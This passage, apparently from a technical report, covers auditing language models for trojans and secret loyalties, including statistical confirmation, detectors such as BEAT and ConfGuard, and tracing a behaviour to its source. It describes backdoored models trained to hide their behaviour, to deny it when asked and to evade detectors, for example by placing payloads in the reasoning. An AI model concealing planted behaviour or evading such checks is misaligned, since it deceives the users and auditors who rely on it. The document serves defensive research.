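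In March, Kruger went further and announced solutions to all three large models. The supposed trigger for the first was "Current date: October 2025". With this in the system prompt, the model agreed to say "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months of 2025 had no effect, nor did October in other years.

In May Kruger reported that all three answers were wrong. The models had only been following the system prompt. Kruger had run the right kind of weight analysis on the first model, but dismissed the "O" and full-stop tokens as noise and chose "October" because it looked more meaningful. Kruger concluded that an auditor must first measure how often the behaviour appears without any trojan. The number of attempts also matters. Kruger had logged more than 5,000 results, and if one harmless prompt in a thousand looks like a trigger, a search of that size will produce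 about five false triggers.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* used reference models but still misidentified the first model's payload as endless repetition of "ODE". GCG found a long, meaningless string that produced this behaviour, but it couldn't find a comparable trigger on the other contest models or a reliable one on the original DeepSeek-V3. Those are good controls, yet the researchers remained doubtful. The behaviour may well have been a side effect of Jane Street's fine-tuning.

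### How often a flag is right

As with self-feeding, most flags will be false alarms if trojans are rare, even when the scanner is much more accurate. Suppose a scanner catches 97% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones, and 1% of models have a trojan. Out of 10,000 models:

| | Trojaned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 97 | 297 | 394 |

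Only 97 of the 394 flagged models have a trojan, so about one flag in four is right. If one model in a thousand had a trojan, about one flag in 32 would be right. Nobody knows what share of commercial models have trojans.

A positive result from a second, equally accurate test would raise the chance from 25% to 91% if the two tests' errors were independent, but often they won't be. BAIT and the Peraton method both look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability, so both could wrongly flag a clean model that has memorised a famous speech.

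The odds are worse when the auditor judges candidate triggers within one model. If 24,000 tokens include one real trigger and 1% of the others also seem to work, there are about 240 false triggers and only one real one.

### A confirmation protocol

An auditor should treat the search and the confirmation as separate experiments. The following procedure works with text alone, apart from access to a reference model:

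1. **Fix the claim.** Write down the candidate trigger, the payload and the rule for recognising it before sending any more prompts.
2. **Use fresh prompts.** Choose about 50 that played no part in the search and cover different subjects. Some of the strings that GCG found for the warm-up model worked alone but were less effective in front of an ordinary question.
3. **Add matched controls.** Send each prompt with the candidate, with nothing added, with a near-miss that differs in one detail, and with an unrelated string of similar length in the same position. Use several near-misses across the prompts, changing a word, a punctuation mark or the capitals.
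4. **Repeat each request.** Draw at least five answers to each version, in a random order, and have someone score them without seeing which version produced them.
5. **Run everything on a reference model.** The best choice is the same model before the suspected tampering. A closely related model is a weaker substitute.

With 50 prompts, four versions, five answers and two models, this takes 2,000 queries, which is enough for a trigger that works half the time. A trigger like Hu and colleagues' rare string, which worked in 1.8% of answers, needs about 165 triggered answers for a 95% chance of at least one success, and more if the successes are concentrated on a few prompts.

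Subtle payloads take more samples to confirm because they also appear without the trigger. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that certain innocuous words made DeepSeek-R1 write more vulnerable code. In a forum post, gersonkroiz describes trying to replicate this with two of the words and a control, using 20 tasks and five answers to each. gersonkroiz found no noticeable difference, but CrowdStrike's report had left out many details of the experiment.

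That leaves 100 answers for each word. If a trigger raised the share of vulnerable code from 20% to 30%, a test of this size would detect the increase only a little more than a third of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 290 answers per group. It would take more if answers to the same task tend to agree, so adding new tasks helps more than collecting extra answers to old ones.

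The pattern of results matters more than any single rate:

| Candidate on the suspect model | Controls on the suspect model | Candidate on the reference model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload appears | No payload | No payload | A narrow trigger, or a side effect of fine-tuning |
| Payload appears | Payload with related strings only | No payload | A broad trigger, as in the warm-up model |
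| Payload appears | Payload with many unrelated strings | No payload | Weak safety training or an unstable model |
| Payload appears | Any result | Payload appears | Ordinary behaviour of this family of models, or a trojan in both |
| No payload | No payload | No payload | A false lead, or a trigger too weak for the number of samples |

The first row is the best result an auditor can hope for, but the "ODE" string suggests that it can still mislead. The payload helps to decide such cases, because endless repetition is a common fault in language models, while a command that downloads a script from a particular address is very unlikely to come from a fine-tuning accident.

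## Auditing for hidden behaviour that has no fixed trigger phrase

An attacker can tie a payload to a kind of situation instead of particular words. For example, a poisoned coding assistant could write weaker code whenever a file path, a comment or the nature of the project suggests that the user works for a rival of the attacker. Searching for trigger strings helps little here because no single string appears in every case. If the payload also varies, the auditor has no fixed output to look for either.

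*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes one form of this problem. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without telling the people who run, audit or use it. Loyalties differ in how many situations activate them and how many actions they allow. The narrowest is an ordinary trojan with one password and one payload. A model with the broadest would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own methods, though Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and agency for that. The nearest known case in a deployed model may have been an accident. In July 2025, Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, which its developer, xAI, said was unintended.

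### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a loyalty between these two extremes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician, A. The models were meant to encourage users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, even if that meant violence or sabotage. Otherwise, they were meant to behave like normal assistants.

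The training set had 60,237 synthetic conversations of three kinds:

- An extreme user wants to help A, and the model encourages extreme action.
- The conversation looks similar, but the condition is missing, and the model refuses.
- An extreme user wants to help a different politician, and the model refuses.

The last two kinds are negative examples, which teach the model when not to act. To measure their effect, Lamerton and Roger trained another 7-billion-parameter model without them and tested both on new conversations:

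| Test conversation | Disloyal-looking refusals included in training | Trained without negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme user who wants to help A | 69.5% | 77% |
| About A, but without the condition | 1.5% | 22% |
| Extreme user who wants to help another politician | 0% | 19% |

The middle column is for the main model, whose training included the refusals as negative examples. A model trained without them learned a cruder rule. It responded in 39% of conversations with extreme users who wanted to act against A, and in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician who resembled A. The refusals therefore made the loyalty harder to find by chance. The other two main models activated in 70% of the conversations that met the condition. These rates may be slightly high, because the language model that scored the answers made five errors in a hand-checked sample of 50, all of them false positives.

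This behaviour took far more training than a fixed trigger did. In the same set-up, a trojan that responded to one odd sentence about a sunset worked every time after 896 examples. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%, which suggests that an attacker would need a lot of control over fine-tuning.

### What the auditor knows

Lamerton and Roger tested the models at five levels of auditor knowledge. At each level they used five static tests, meaning tests with prompts written in advance:

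- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of an answer that admits to one
- writing the start of a "hidden scratchpad" in which the model plans its answer
- giving the model raw text to continue, such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to"
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

Each test had ten prompts, and the researchers sampled three answers to each, giving 30 answers per test and 150 per level for each model.

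| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the name | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

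Each percentage is the share of the 150 answers that revealed the loyalty. Knowing the name helped more than knowing the condition. Direct questions, which need only chat access, did about as well as any other method. They revealed the loyalty in 17% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter model at level 4 and 33% from the largest model at level 5.

A test that scored 0% may still work occasionally. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates reasonably consistent with a count. For zero successes in n tries, its upper end is 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84), so 0 of 30 allows a true rate of up to about 11%, and 0 of 150 allows up to 2.5%. These limits are a little too low, because each test used only ten different prompts.

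Repeating a test could make up for the low rates at level 4, because one that works 6% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 49 independent tries. The auditor would still have to recognise the true answer. Models often invent hidden loyalties when pressed to confess, and Lamerton and Roger rejected about a third of the admissions their automatic judge had flagged. They could do this because they knew the real loyalty. An auditor who didn't would have no obvious way to choose between the confessions.

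### An automated auditor, and the trouble with clean models

Petri, an open-source auditing agent, can react to the model's replies. One language model plays the user over several turns, following a short instruction about what to look for, and another scores the conversation. Lamerton and Roger ran Petri 20 times on each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, the trained models scored close to the original Qwen models.

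At level 5, Petri played angry supporters of A who were willing to break the law. The researchers read the transcripts themselves and found the loyalty in 40% of conversations with the smallest model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest. But the clean version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. With only 20 conversations per model, that difference could be chance, but the result clearly can't be used to tell which model was trained. A small model with weak safety training may go along with an extreme user whoever the politician is.

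The loyalty also appeared less often with Petri than in the researchers' own test conversations, so the audit may have failed partly because the behaviour carried over poorly to new situations, rather than because it was well hidden. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better training data could make the behaviour more reliable.

### Screening the training data

A provider can look for poison in the data before training. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models in which poisoned conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. They kept the amount of poison roughly constant and diluted it with more ordinary conversations, so the experiment does not test a smaller attack. The loyalty remained, with activation rates between 55.5% and 64.5%, while the static tests at level 4 found it at most once in 150 answers.

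They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mix on a scale of concern from 1 to 5:

| Share of data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Lamerton and Roger conclude that screening identifies poison reliably, but nine conversations are weak evidence for that. At the lowest rate, a provider that screened a million conversations might have 30,000 to check, about two thirds of them harmless. Still, a single conversation in which an assistant helps to plan political violence would be enough reason to investigate. Screening would be harder if the payload were slightly worse code or slightly warmer praise. API users can't do this screening themselves.

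### Changing one detail at a time

An outsider can instead send matched prompts that differ in only one detail, such as the name of a politician, company or country. If the model treats them differently, that detail is the likely reason. The outsider only needs a way to score the answers, not a confession or a fixed payload.

The clean model's 70% shows why a reference model still matters. Let p be the rate of suspicious answers. For a suspected principal A and a control B, the useful quantity is

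(p for A − p for B) in the suspect model − (p for A − p for B) in the reference model

Suppose the suspect model helps extreme supporters of A in 50% of conversations and extreme supporters of B in 10%, while the reference model helps them in 30% and 25%. The suspect model's gap is 40 percentage points and the reference model's is 5, so the result is 35 points. If the reference model also had a gap of 40 points, the auditor would have found an ordinary bias in that family of models.

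Lamerton and Roger tried the first half of this comparison at level 5, replacing A with four other politicians. The static tests revealed a loyalty to A in 18% of 50 answers, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. This difference is in the expected direction, but the intervals overlap. Petri's scores were also higher for A on three of its four measures. At level 4, where the auditor knew the name but not the condition, Petri's scores showed no meaningful difference.

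It makes sense to include both politicians similar to A and very different ones as controls. The model trained without refusals extended its loyalty to politicians who resembled A, so an auditor who compared A only with close allies could have missed that loyalty.

An auditor who doesn't know the principal has to test many candidates. Testing 100 politicians under 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a search like this prohibitively expensive, though a government or large company could probably afford one of that size. A bigger obstacle is that the search can only succeed if it includes both the right name and the right condition.

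Matched prompts have already shown differences in public models, though mostly expected ones. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) sent 46 models 32 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 32 parallel questions. Those that treated the two sets differently were mainly Chinese models served through APIs. Six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese, so an auditor who changes the topic and the language together can't tell which one caused a difference.

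Results can also depend on the endpoint, so a finding about one may not hold for another that uses the same model name. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. R1's answers differed significantly from the other models' answers, but those from a copy hosted on Amazon Web Services did not. On 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States, neither version stood out.

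### Politically sensitive details and insecure code

CrowdStrike's November 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1 is a large matched-prompt test with a subtler payload. The security company tested the open weights of the full 671-billion-parameter model, not DeepSeek's API or app, so that the provider's filters couldn't affect the answers. API users might see different rates.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and paired each with 121 versions of the system prompt. The basic version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a detail irrelevant to the task about who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company "based in Taiwan". Each model answered every prompt five times, giving 30,250 answers per model, or 250 for each version. Another language model scored the code, and its judgement of whether code was vulnerable matched a human reviewer's in 91% of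 85 cases.

When the prompt had no added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this rise of 8.2 percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, relative to the baseline. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

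Is a difference of that size real? The number of answers needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 19% and 27.2%, n is about 410 answers per version. With 250 answers per version, the chance of detecting the difference is about 59%. If an attacker raised the rate only from 19% to 21%, the auditor would need about 6,300 answers per version.

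Testing many details requires a larger sample. If both rates come from 250 independent answers, a difference as large as the one for Tibet would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Among 120 comparisons with the basic prompt, about six would be significant at the 5% level even if no detail had a real effect. Dividing the significance level by 120 to correct for this raises n to about 1,000. CrowdStrike reports that several details had statistically significant effects but doesn't explain how it allowed for the number of comparisons.

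The pattern is more convincing than the single figure for Tibet, because chance alone would not be expected to favour subjects that are sensitive in China. The refusals are even stronger evidence. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Its reasoning sometimes contained a full plan for the code before it refused.

The failed replication by gersonkroiz does not rule out an effect from CrowdStrike's triggers. Besides the small test of 20 tasks, it included a larger one with 282 coding samples, two of the triggers and a control. A program that checks code for known flaws scored the answers, and the rates of flawed code did not differ noticeably. Assuming one answer per sample and true rates of 19% and 27.2%, a test of this size would miss the difference about a third of the time.

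An auditor can detect a smaller difference with the same number of answers by using the same tasks in both versions of the prompt and comparing the results task by task, because some tasks produce flawed code with either version. Blind scoring also requires removing the changed detail from the answers, since a comment in the code might mention Tibet and reveal which version was used.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training to meet them may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which could then have affected its code. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

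Later experiments make such an accident more plausible. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. Both models seemed fine in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and did so more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. Bad code led to bad answers elsewhere, which is the reverse of what CrowdStrike suggests. But the experiments show that a model can acquire something like a trigger that nobody chose, which is another reason why behaviour alone doesn't reveal intent.

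### Audits that found more

Some auditors in 2026 had more success without knowing the hidden behaviour in advance. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models based on Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

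An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent always had ordinary chat access, and the researchers added one tool at a time:

| Added tool | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | Chat | 30.9% |
| Batches of answers with chosen openings | Prefill | 51.6% |
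| Batches of user messages written by the model | Raw text | 53.2% |
| Batches of raw text continuations | Raw text | 58.0% |

A helper model wrote the varied prompts for each batch. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the last three tools did no better than chat. The agent often ignored these tools, and it never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Petri's transcripts sometimes led the agent to follow up the wrong ideas, because Petri's standard scenarios focus on dramatic acts such as sabotage.

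Letting the model write user messages worked especially well for the behaviour that depended on who the user was. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. The agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, though chat alone rarely revealed it. This resembles the recitation method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, but it recovers the type of user that triggers the behaviour instead of a trigger string.

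These results are less encouraging for a loyalty like the one to A. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Among models that learned from example conversations, as Lamerton and Roger's did, and then had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent also worked from the premise that every model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often it would wrongly flag a clean model.

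Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use training itself as the test. They fine-tune the suspect model on open examples of the behaviour they suspect, but let only a small share of the weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this with

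R = score after training a fraction of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

where the score is how strongly the behaviour appears in new answers. If R is near 1, the small change was enough.

One test used five models, each with 8 billion parameters, that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. The wording of that prompt varied, so there was no fixed phrase to find. Ten prompt-based attacks, five of them using prefill, failed to distinguish these models from clean ones. Training 5% of the weights on 450 examples distinguished all five from their clean counterparts.

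The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody is known to have planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for the other two behaviours. These values match the search results, although safety training may also make anger and drug advice harder to teach.

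An auditor needs examples of the right kind of behaviour, but they don't have to match exactly. On seven of the AuditBench models, 200 examples on related subjects were enough. The auditor also needs control over which weights change. Kane and colleagues worked directly with the weights, and suggest that companies could adapt their fine-tuning services to offer the test without releasing the weights. They haven't measured how often the test gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The test also doesn't show which situation brings the behaviour out, so the auditor would still have to find that with matched prompts.

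## Checking prompts and answers while the model is in use

A user who can't rule out a trojan in advance can still check each request as it comes in. This is in one way easier than searching the whole model for a trigger among billions of possibilities, because a request that sets off a trojan already contains the trigger, perhaps in the user's message, an attached file or a retrieved web page. The check only has to decide whether this request is making the model behave abnormally.

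A check that runs while the model is in use has to decide quickly and without too many false alarms. A clean result applies only to that request, since the next one may contain the trigger.

### Adding a request the model should refuse

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAT, a check for trojans that switch off a model's refusals. BEAT is designed for a company that builds an application on someone else's model and can only exchange text with it. An attacker who knows the trigger could make the application write malware or fake news, even though the model refuses such requests in ordinary tests.

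BEAT uses a harmful request as a probe, such as a request for a program that hacks into a government database. It puts the user's input after the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. Inputs without the trigger make little difference, even if they are harmful themselves, but an input with the trigger often makes the model start to answer the probe.

The check works as follows:

1. Try ten harmful requests on the model and choose the one with the most consistent answers as the probe. If the model sometimes answered the probe anyway, a trigger would change less.
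2. Collect ten answers to the probe alone, stopping each after ten tokens, because models usually refuse at the start. Store these for reuse.
3. For each incoming request, collect ten answers of the same length to the probe followed by the request.
4. Use a small text-embedding model to turn every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
5. Compute the distance D between the two sets of vectors, and flag the request if D is above a threshold.

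The distance is

D = min Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ · d(vᵢ, wⱼ)

- vᵢ is the vector for the i-th answer to the probe alone, and wⱼ the vector for the j-th answer to the probe with the request.
- d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way.
- fᵢⱼ is the weight that pairs answer i with answer j. The weights for each answer add up to 1/10, and the minimum is over all such pairings.

D is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of answers. With ten answers in each set, it equals the average distance between paired answers under the one-to-one pairing that makes this average smallest. Suppose the model refuses the probe all ten times when the probe is sent alone, but only six times when the request follows it. If two refusals are typically 0.05 apart and a refusal and a compliant answer are 0.8 apart, D is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.35.

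Yi and colleagues scored 100 ordinary requests and set BEAT's threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, which should give a false alarm rate of about 5%. On new requests, the rate was 5% for a Llama model and 7% to 8% for a Mistral model. BEAT caught at least 99% of triggered requests on both.

### How well BEAT works

Yi and colleagues planted trojans in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and GPT-3.5-turbo, using 150 training examples, 50 of them poisoned. The triggers were the word "SUDO", an invented phrase and a passage of Shakespeare. They also tested the five trojaned Llama 2 models from the 2024 contest.

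At a 5% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught every triggered request in every combination, and its average ROC-AUC was 0.996. It also caught every triggered request on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, where the researchers tested only the trigger "SUDO". Detection remained effective at temperatures up to 1, so the newest Claude models' minimum temperature of 1 shouldn't prevent its use.

BEAT did much worse in a later test. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested it on five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, again with a Shakespeare trigger. At a 5% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught at most 2% of triggered requests. On three of the models, triggered requests tended to score lower than clean ones.

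The survey attributes BEAT's poor detection to weak safety training in small models, but this can't be the whole explanation. In its other experiments with the same attack, one 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused nearly every harmful request without the trigger and complied with at least 80% of them with it. BEAT should have worked well on this model, but its detection rate was again only 2%. The perfect scores in the original experiments may therefore not carry over. A user can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests, but not the detection rate for an unknown trigger.

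Attackers can also adapt. Yi and colleagues tried several ways to evade BEAT on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Attacker's change | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.998 |
| Use a sentence structure as the trigger | 0.937, or 0.965 with three probes |
| Tell the model, in the request, to start with a refusal | 0.886 |
| Train the model to refuse first and then comply | 0.474, or 0.961 when BEAT reads 50 tokens |
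| Train the model to keep refusing BEAT's exact probe | 0.426 |

Yi and colleagues consider the last attack unrealistic because an attacker wouldn't know the probe. That is reasonable if the service writes its own probes and changes them often. But Yi and colleagues took theirs from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, so an attacker could train a model on the whole list.

### Why BEAT misses bad code and slanted claims

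BEAT looks for a change in refusals, so it can only detect trojans that affect them. When a request contains the customer's name that triggers the coding assistant's faulty login check, the model still refuses the probe asking for help hacking a database, and BEAT passes the request. BEAT would also miss a trojan that makes the model praise a politician. A trojan that replaces every answer with a fixed sentence might change the response to the probe enough for BEAT to detect it, but Yi and colleagues didn't test one.

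The survey tested trojans that make a model mislabel the sentiment or topic of a text. At a 5% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught between 0% and 2% of triggered inputs. On one model it had a ROC-AUC of 0.926 but caught only 1% of triggered inputs, so a live service should judge a detector by how many it catches at a tolerable number of false alarms.

A filter around the model can also hide the trojan. If the provider blocks probes before they reach the model, every answer is a refusal, whether or not the probe contains a trigger.

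### Three other checks

ONION, from 2021, looks for words that don't belong in the input. It removes one word at a time and uses GPT-2, a small older language model, to measure how much more predictable the text becomes. *MSDT* (2022) gives the score for word i as

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ its perplexity without that word. If removing "cf" lowers the perplexity from 250 to 90, "cf" scores 160 and ONION treats it as a likely trigger. According to Hasan and Hossain, ONION reduced attack success by more than 40% on average in its original tests, which used small text classifiers, and cost about 1% in accuracy.

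ONION needs no access to the suspect model, but a trigger that reads naturally defeats it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ConfGuard* that ONION caught 1% to 7% of requests whose trigger was a sentence structure. Hu and colleagues' trigger, a file path containing "anthropic", would look normal in a programmer's request. ONION can also miss odd words. In Yi and colleagues' tests, with a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught at most 4% of requests containing "SUDO".

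*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer. The method is based on the idea that a trojan takes a shortcut from the trigger to the payload. It asks the model the same question again, with a worked example that shows how to reason through each option. Another language model then looks for a changed answer, a mention of a trigger or special rule, or reasoning that contradicts the original answer. The method needs only the text sent to and returned by the model.

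On four sets of multiple-choice questions, the method caught 86% to 95% of triggered questions on GPT-4. The false-alarm rate was 3% on school science questions but 57% on algebra problems, where asking for reasoning often changes the answer even without a trigger. Li and colleagues planted these trojans by adding instructions to the prompt, so their results don't show how well the method would work against a trojan from poisoned training data.

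An attacker can defeat the check by putting the payload in the reasoning. *Critical-CoT* (2026) describes a model that adds a step multiplying its result by 2.1 whenever "@_@" appears, so the wrong answer still follows from the reasoning. Li and colleagues tried a similar attack on GPT-4o and still caught 77% of triggered maths problems, but only 52% of triggered letter puzzles. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) notes that some trojans also make a model skip its reasoning, which leaves nothing to inspect.

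ConfGuard checks the model's answer rather than the prompt. Like BAIT, it relies on a trojaned model assigning very high probability to each token in a fixed payload. It counts consecutive tokens whose probability is above 0.99 and stops the answer when the count exceeds ten. Normal text usually has a token at or below that threshold before then, which resets the count.

Wang and colleagues tested the check on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and payloads such as a command that downloads and runs a script. For that command, average detection rates ranged from 94% to nearly 100%, and average false-alarm rates from 1% to 19%. The check added 0.02 seconds to an answer that took 5.42 seconds.

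ConfGuard needs the probability of the most likely token at each step, which many newer APIs don't return. An attacker should be able to defeat it by varying the payload's wording or keeping the payload to ten tokens or fewer. Lower poison rates also weakened detection on one dataset. The measured false-alarm rates may be lower than those in real use, because the test answers had at most 50 tokens and longer answers have more chances to include a run of predictable text, such as a software licence or standard code.

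### A service with 100,000 requests a day

BEAT needs ten short answers for each request, so this service would make a million extra calls a day, or about 12 a second. Suppose each request and each normal answer has 500 tokens, and the probe has 20. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the normal traffic costs $300 a day. BEAT adds $570, mostly because the model reads every request ten more times. An API that returned ten answers to one prompt and charged for reading it once would cut the added cost to $102.

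*STAR* (2026) argues that checks with repeated queries are too slow and expensive for real-time services. BEAT's delay may be manageable, because the service can run the check while the model writes its normal answer. On the researchers' own hardware, ten short answers took 0.67 seconds when generated together and 2.78 seconds one after another. A commercial provider might also object to an account that sends a million harmful prompts a day.

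False alarms are the bigger problem. Suppose ten of the day's requests contain a trigger. With a 5% false-alarm rate and perfect detection, BEAT would raise about 5,010 alarms, nearly all of them false, as with whole-model scans. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 167 hours, or a day's work for about 21 people. If BEAT caught only 2% of triggered requests, as in the later test, it would find one about every five days.

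| Check | Extra work per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| BEAT | 1,000,000 ten-token answers | About 5,000, at a 5% rate |
| ONION | One run of a small local model for each word | About 5,000, if the user sets the threshold for a 5% rate |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 100,000 answers with reasoning and 100,000 judgements | 3,000 to 57,000, at the lowest and highest GPT-4 rates above |
| ConfGuard | Almost none | About 5,300, at the average rate for a Llama model on chat data |

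Raising the threshold would reduce the alarms, but the service would need more data to set it. Getting 50 false alarms a day requires a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and 100 ordinary requests are too few to find the threshold for that rate. With 20,000 requests, about ten would score above it, enough for a rough estimate. Yi and colleagues don't report how many triggered requests BEAT would catch at such a strict setting.

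The service could instead repeat the check on flagged requests with a different probe. This would take about 50,000 more calls and leave about 250 false alarms, or more if strange requests tend to disturb both probes.

Checking only requests that could do serious damage takes less computation than checking every request. If 2% of about 100,000 daily requests lead an agent to run a command, a check with a 5% false-alarm rate gives about 100 false alarms a day. The service should hold each command until the check finishes.

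### What to record when an alarm fires

An alarm is only a lead, and the provider may change the model before anyone investigates. The service should therefore save enough to repeat the request exactly:

- the full input, including the system prompt, earlier messages, files, retrieved pages and tool results, before any filter removes words
- the full answer, any token probabilities and any command the model tried to run
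- the time, request number, endpoint, model version and sampling settings
- the account that sent the request and the source of each retrieved document
- the check's score and threshold, and for BEAT, the probe and both sets of answers
- what the service did next, such as blocking the answer

When a request raises an alarm, the service should rerun it several times straight away, with and without the suspicious part. It also helps to keep a random sample of requests that raised no alarm, to see how often the same words appear in normal traffic. Logs of these requests may contain private data, so the service should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. Investigators may later use the logs to look for the training data responsible for the suspicious behavior.

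Once an investigator confirms a trigger, the service can screen prompts for it. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained trojaned models to name their own likely triggers, then had a separate language model check incoming prompts for those or similar triggers. Across five kinds of trojan, including one that wrote insecure code, this filter was right 95.6% of the time on average. The training requires the model's weights, but a user who found the trigger another way could run the same kind of filter through an API.

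## What an outsider can establish about the source

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that a coding assistant writes a security flaw into the login check whenever one customer's name appears, and the provider refuses to help. The cause could be a hidden instruction, a retrieved document, a change made by the company that runs the endpoint, the developer's training, or training data that someone else wrote. The auditor should check these in roughly that order, because the earlier ones are easier to rule out and can produce the same behavior as the later ones.

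Each check changes one thing and reruns prompts that have already produced the payload. If the payload appeared in half of the answers before the change and in none of 20 after it, the change almost certainly mattered, since luck alone would give that result about once in a million attempts.

### Hidden instructions and retrieved text

The simplest check is to send the trigger through the developer's API, where the auditor writes the system prompt. If the fault disappears, the most likely causes are the app's instructions, filters and tools, though the app may run a different version of the model. If the fault remains, a hidden instruction could still be the cause. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on testing endpoints, notes that honest hosts add default system prompts, usually without documenting them.

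The auditor can also ask the model for its instructions. In the university lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, Finlayson (2026) describes prompts that get a model to repeat its system message, and programs that learn to reconstruct hidden text from a model's output. A model can also produce instructions it was never given, so the auditor should ask several times in separate conversations. A better test is to give the recovered text to a copy of the model on another host. If that copy starts writing the faulty login check, the instruction is enough to cause the fault. Failing to recover any instructions is only weak evidence that there are none.

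To test whether the payload comes from retrieval, the auditor turns off search and stored memory and repeats the request from a new account. If the payload disappears, pasting the suspected page into the prompt should bring it back. Some endpoints may search without showing it. A question about this morning's news will often reveal the hidden search, because a model without retrieval can't know the answer.

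*The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 14,000 conversations with search-enabled models and found that the models often failed to credit pages they had used. A cited page is worth investigating as a possible source, but the model may also have retrieved pages it didn't cite.

### Companies between the user and the model

Many programmers reach a model through a router, a service that forwards requests to several providers. The router decrypts each request and answer, which lets it change them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a malicious router can rewrite a command before the user's agent runs it, and can wait for a certain keyword, tool name or number of requests before doing so. To the user, this would look just like a trojan in the model. For example, the router could add a security hole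 to a login check even though the model's weights are clean.

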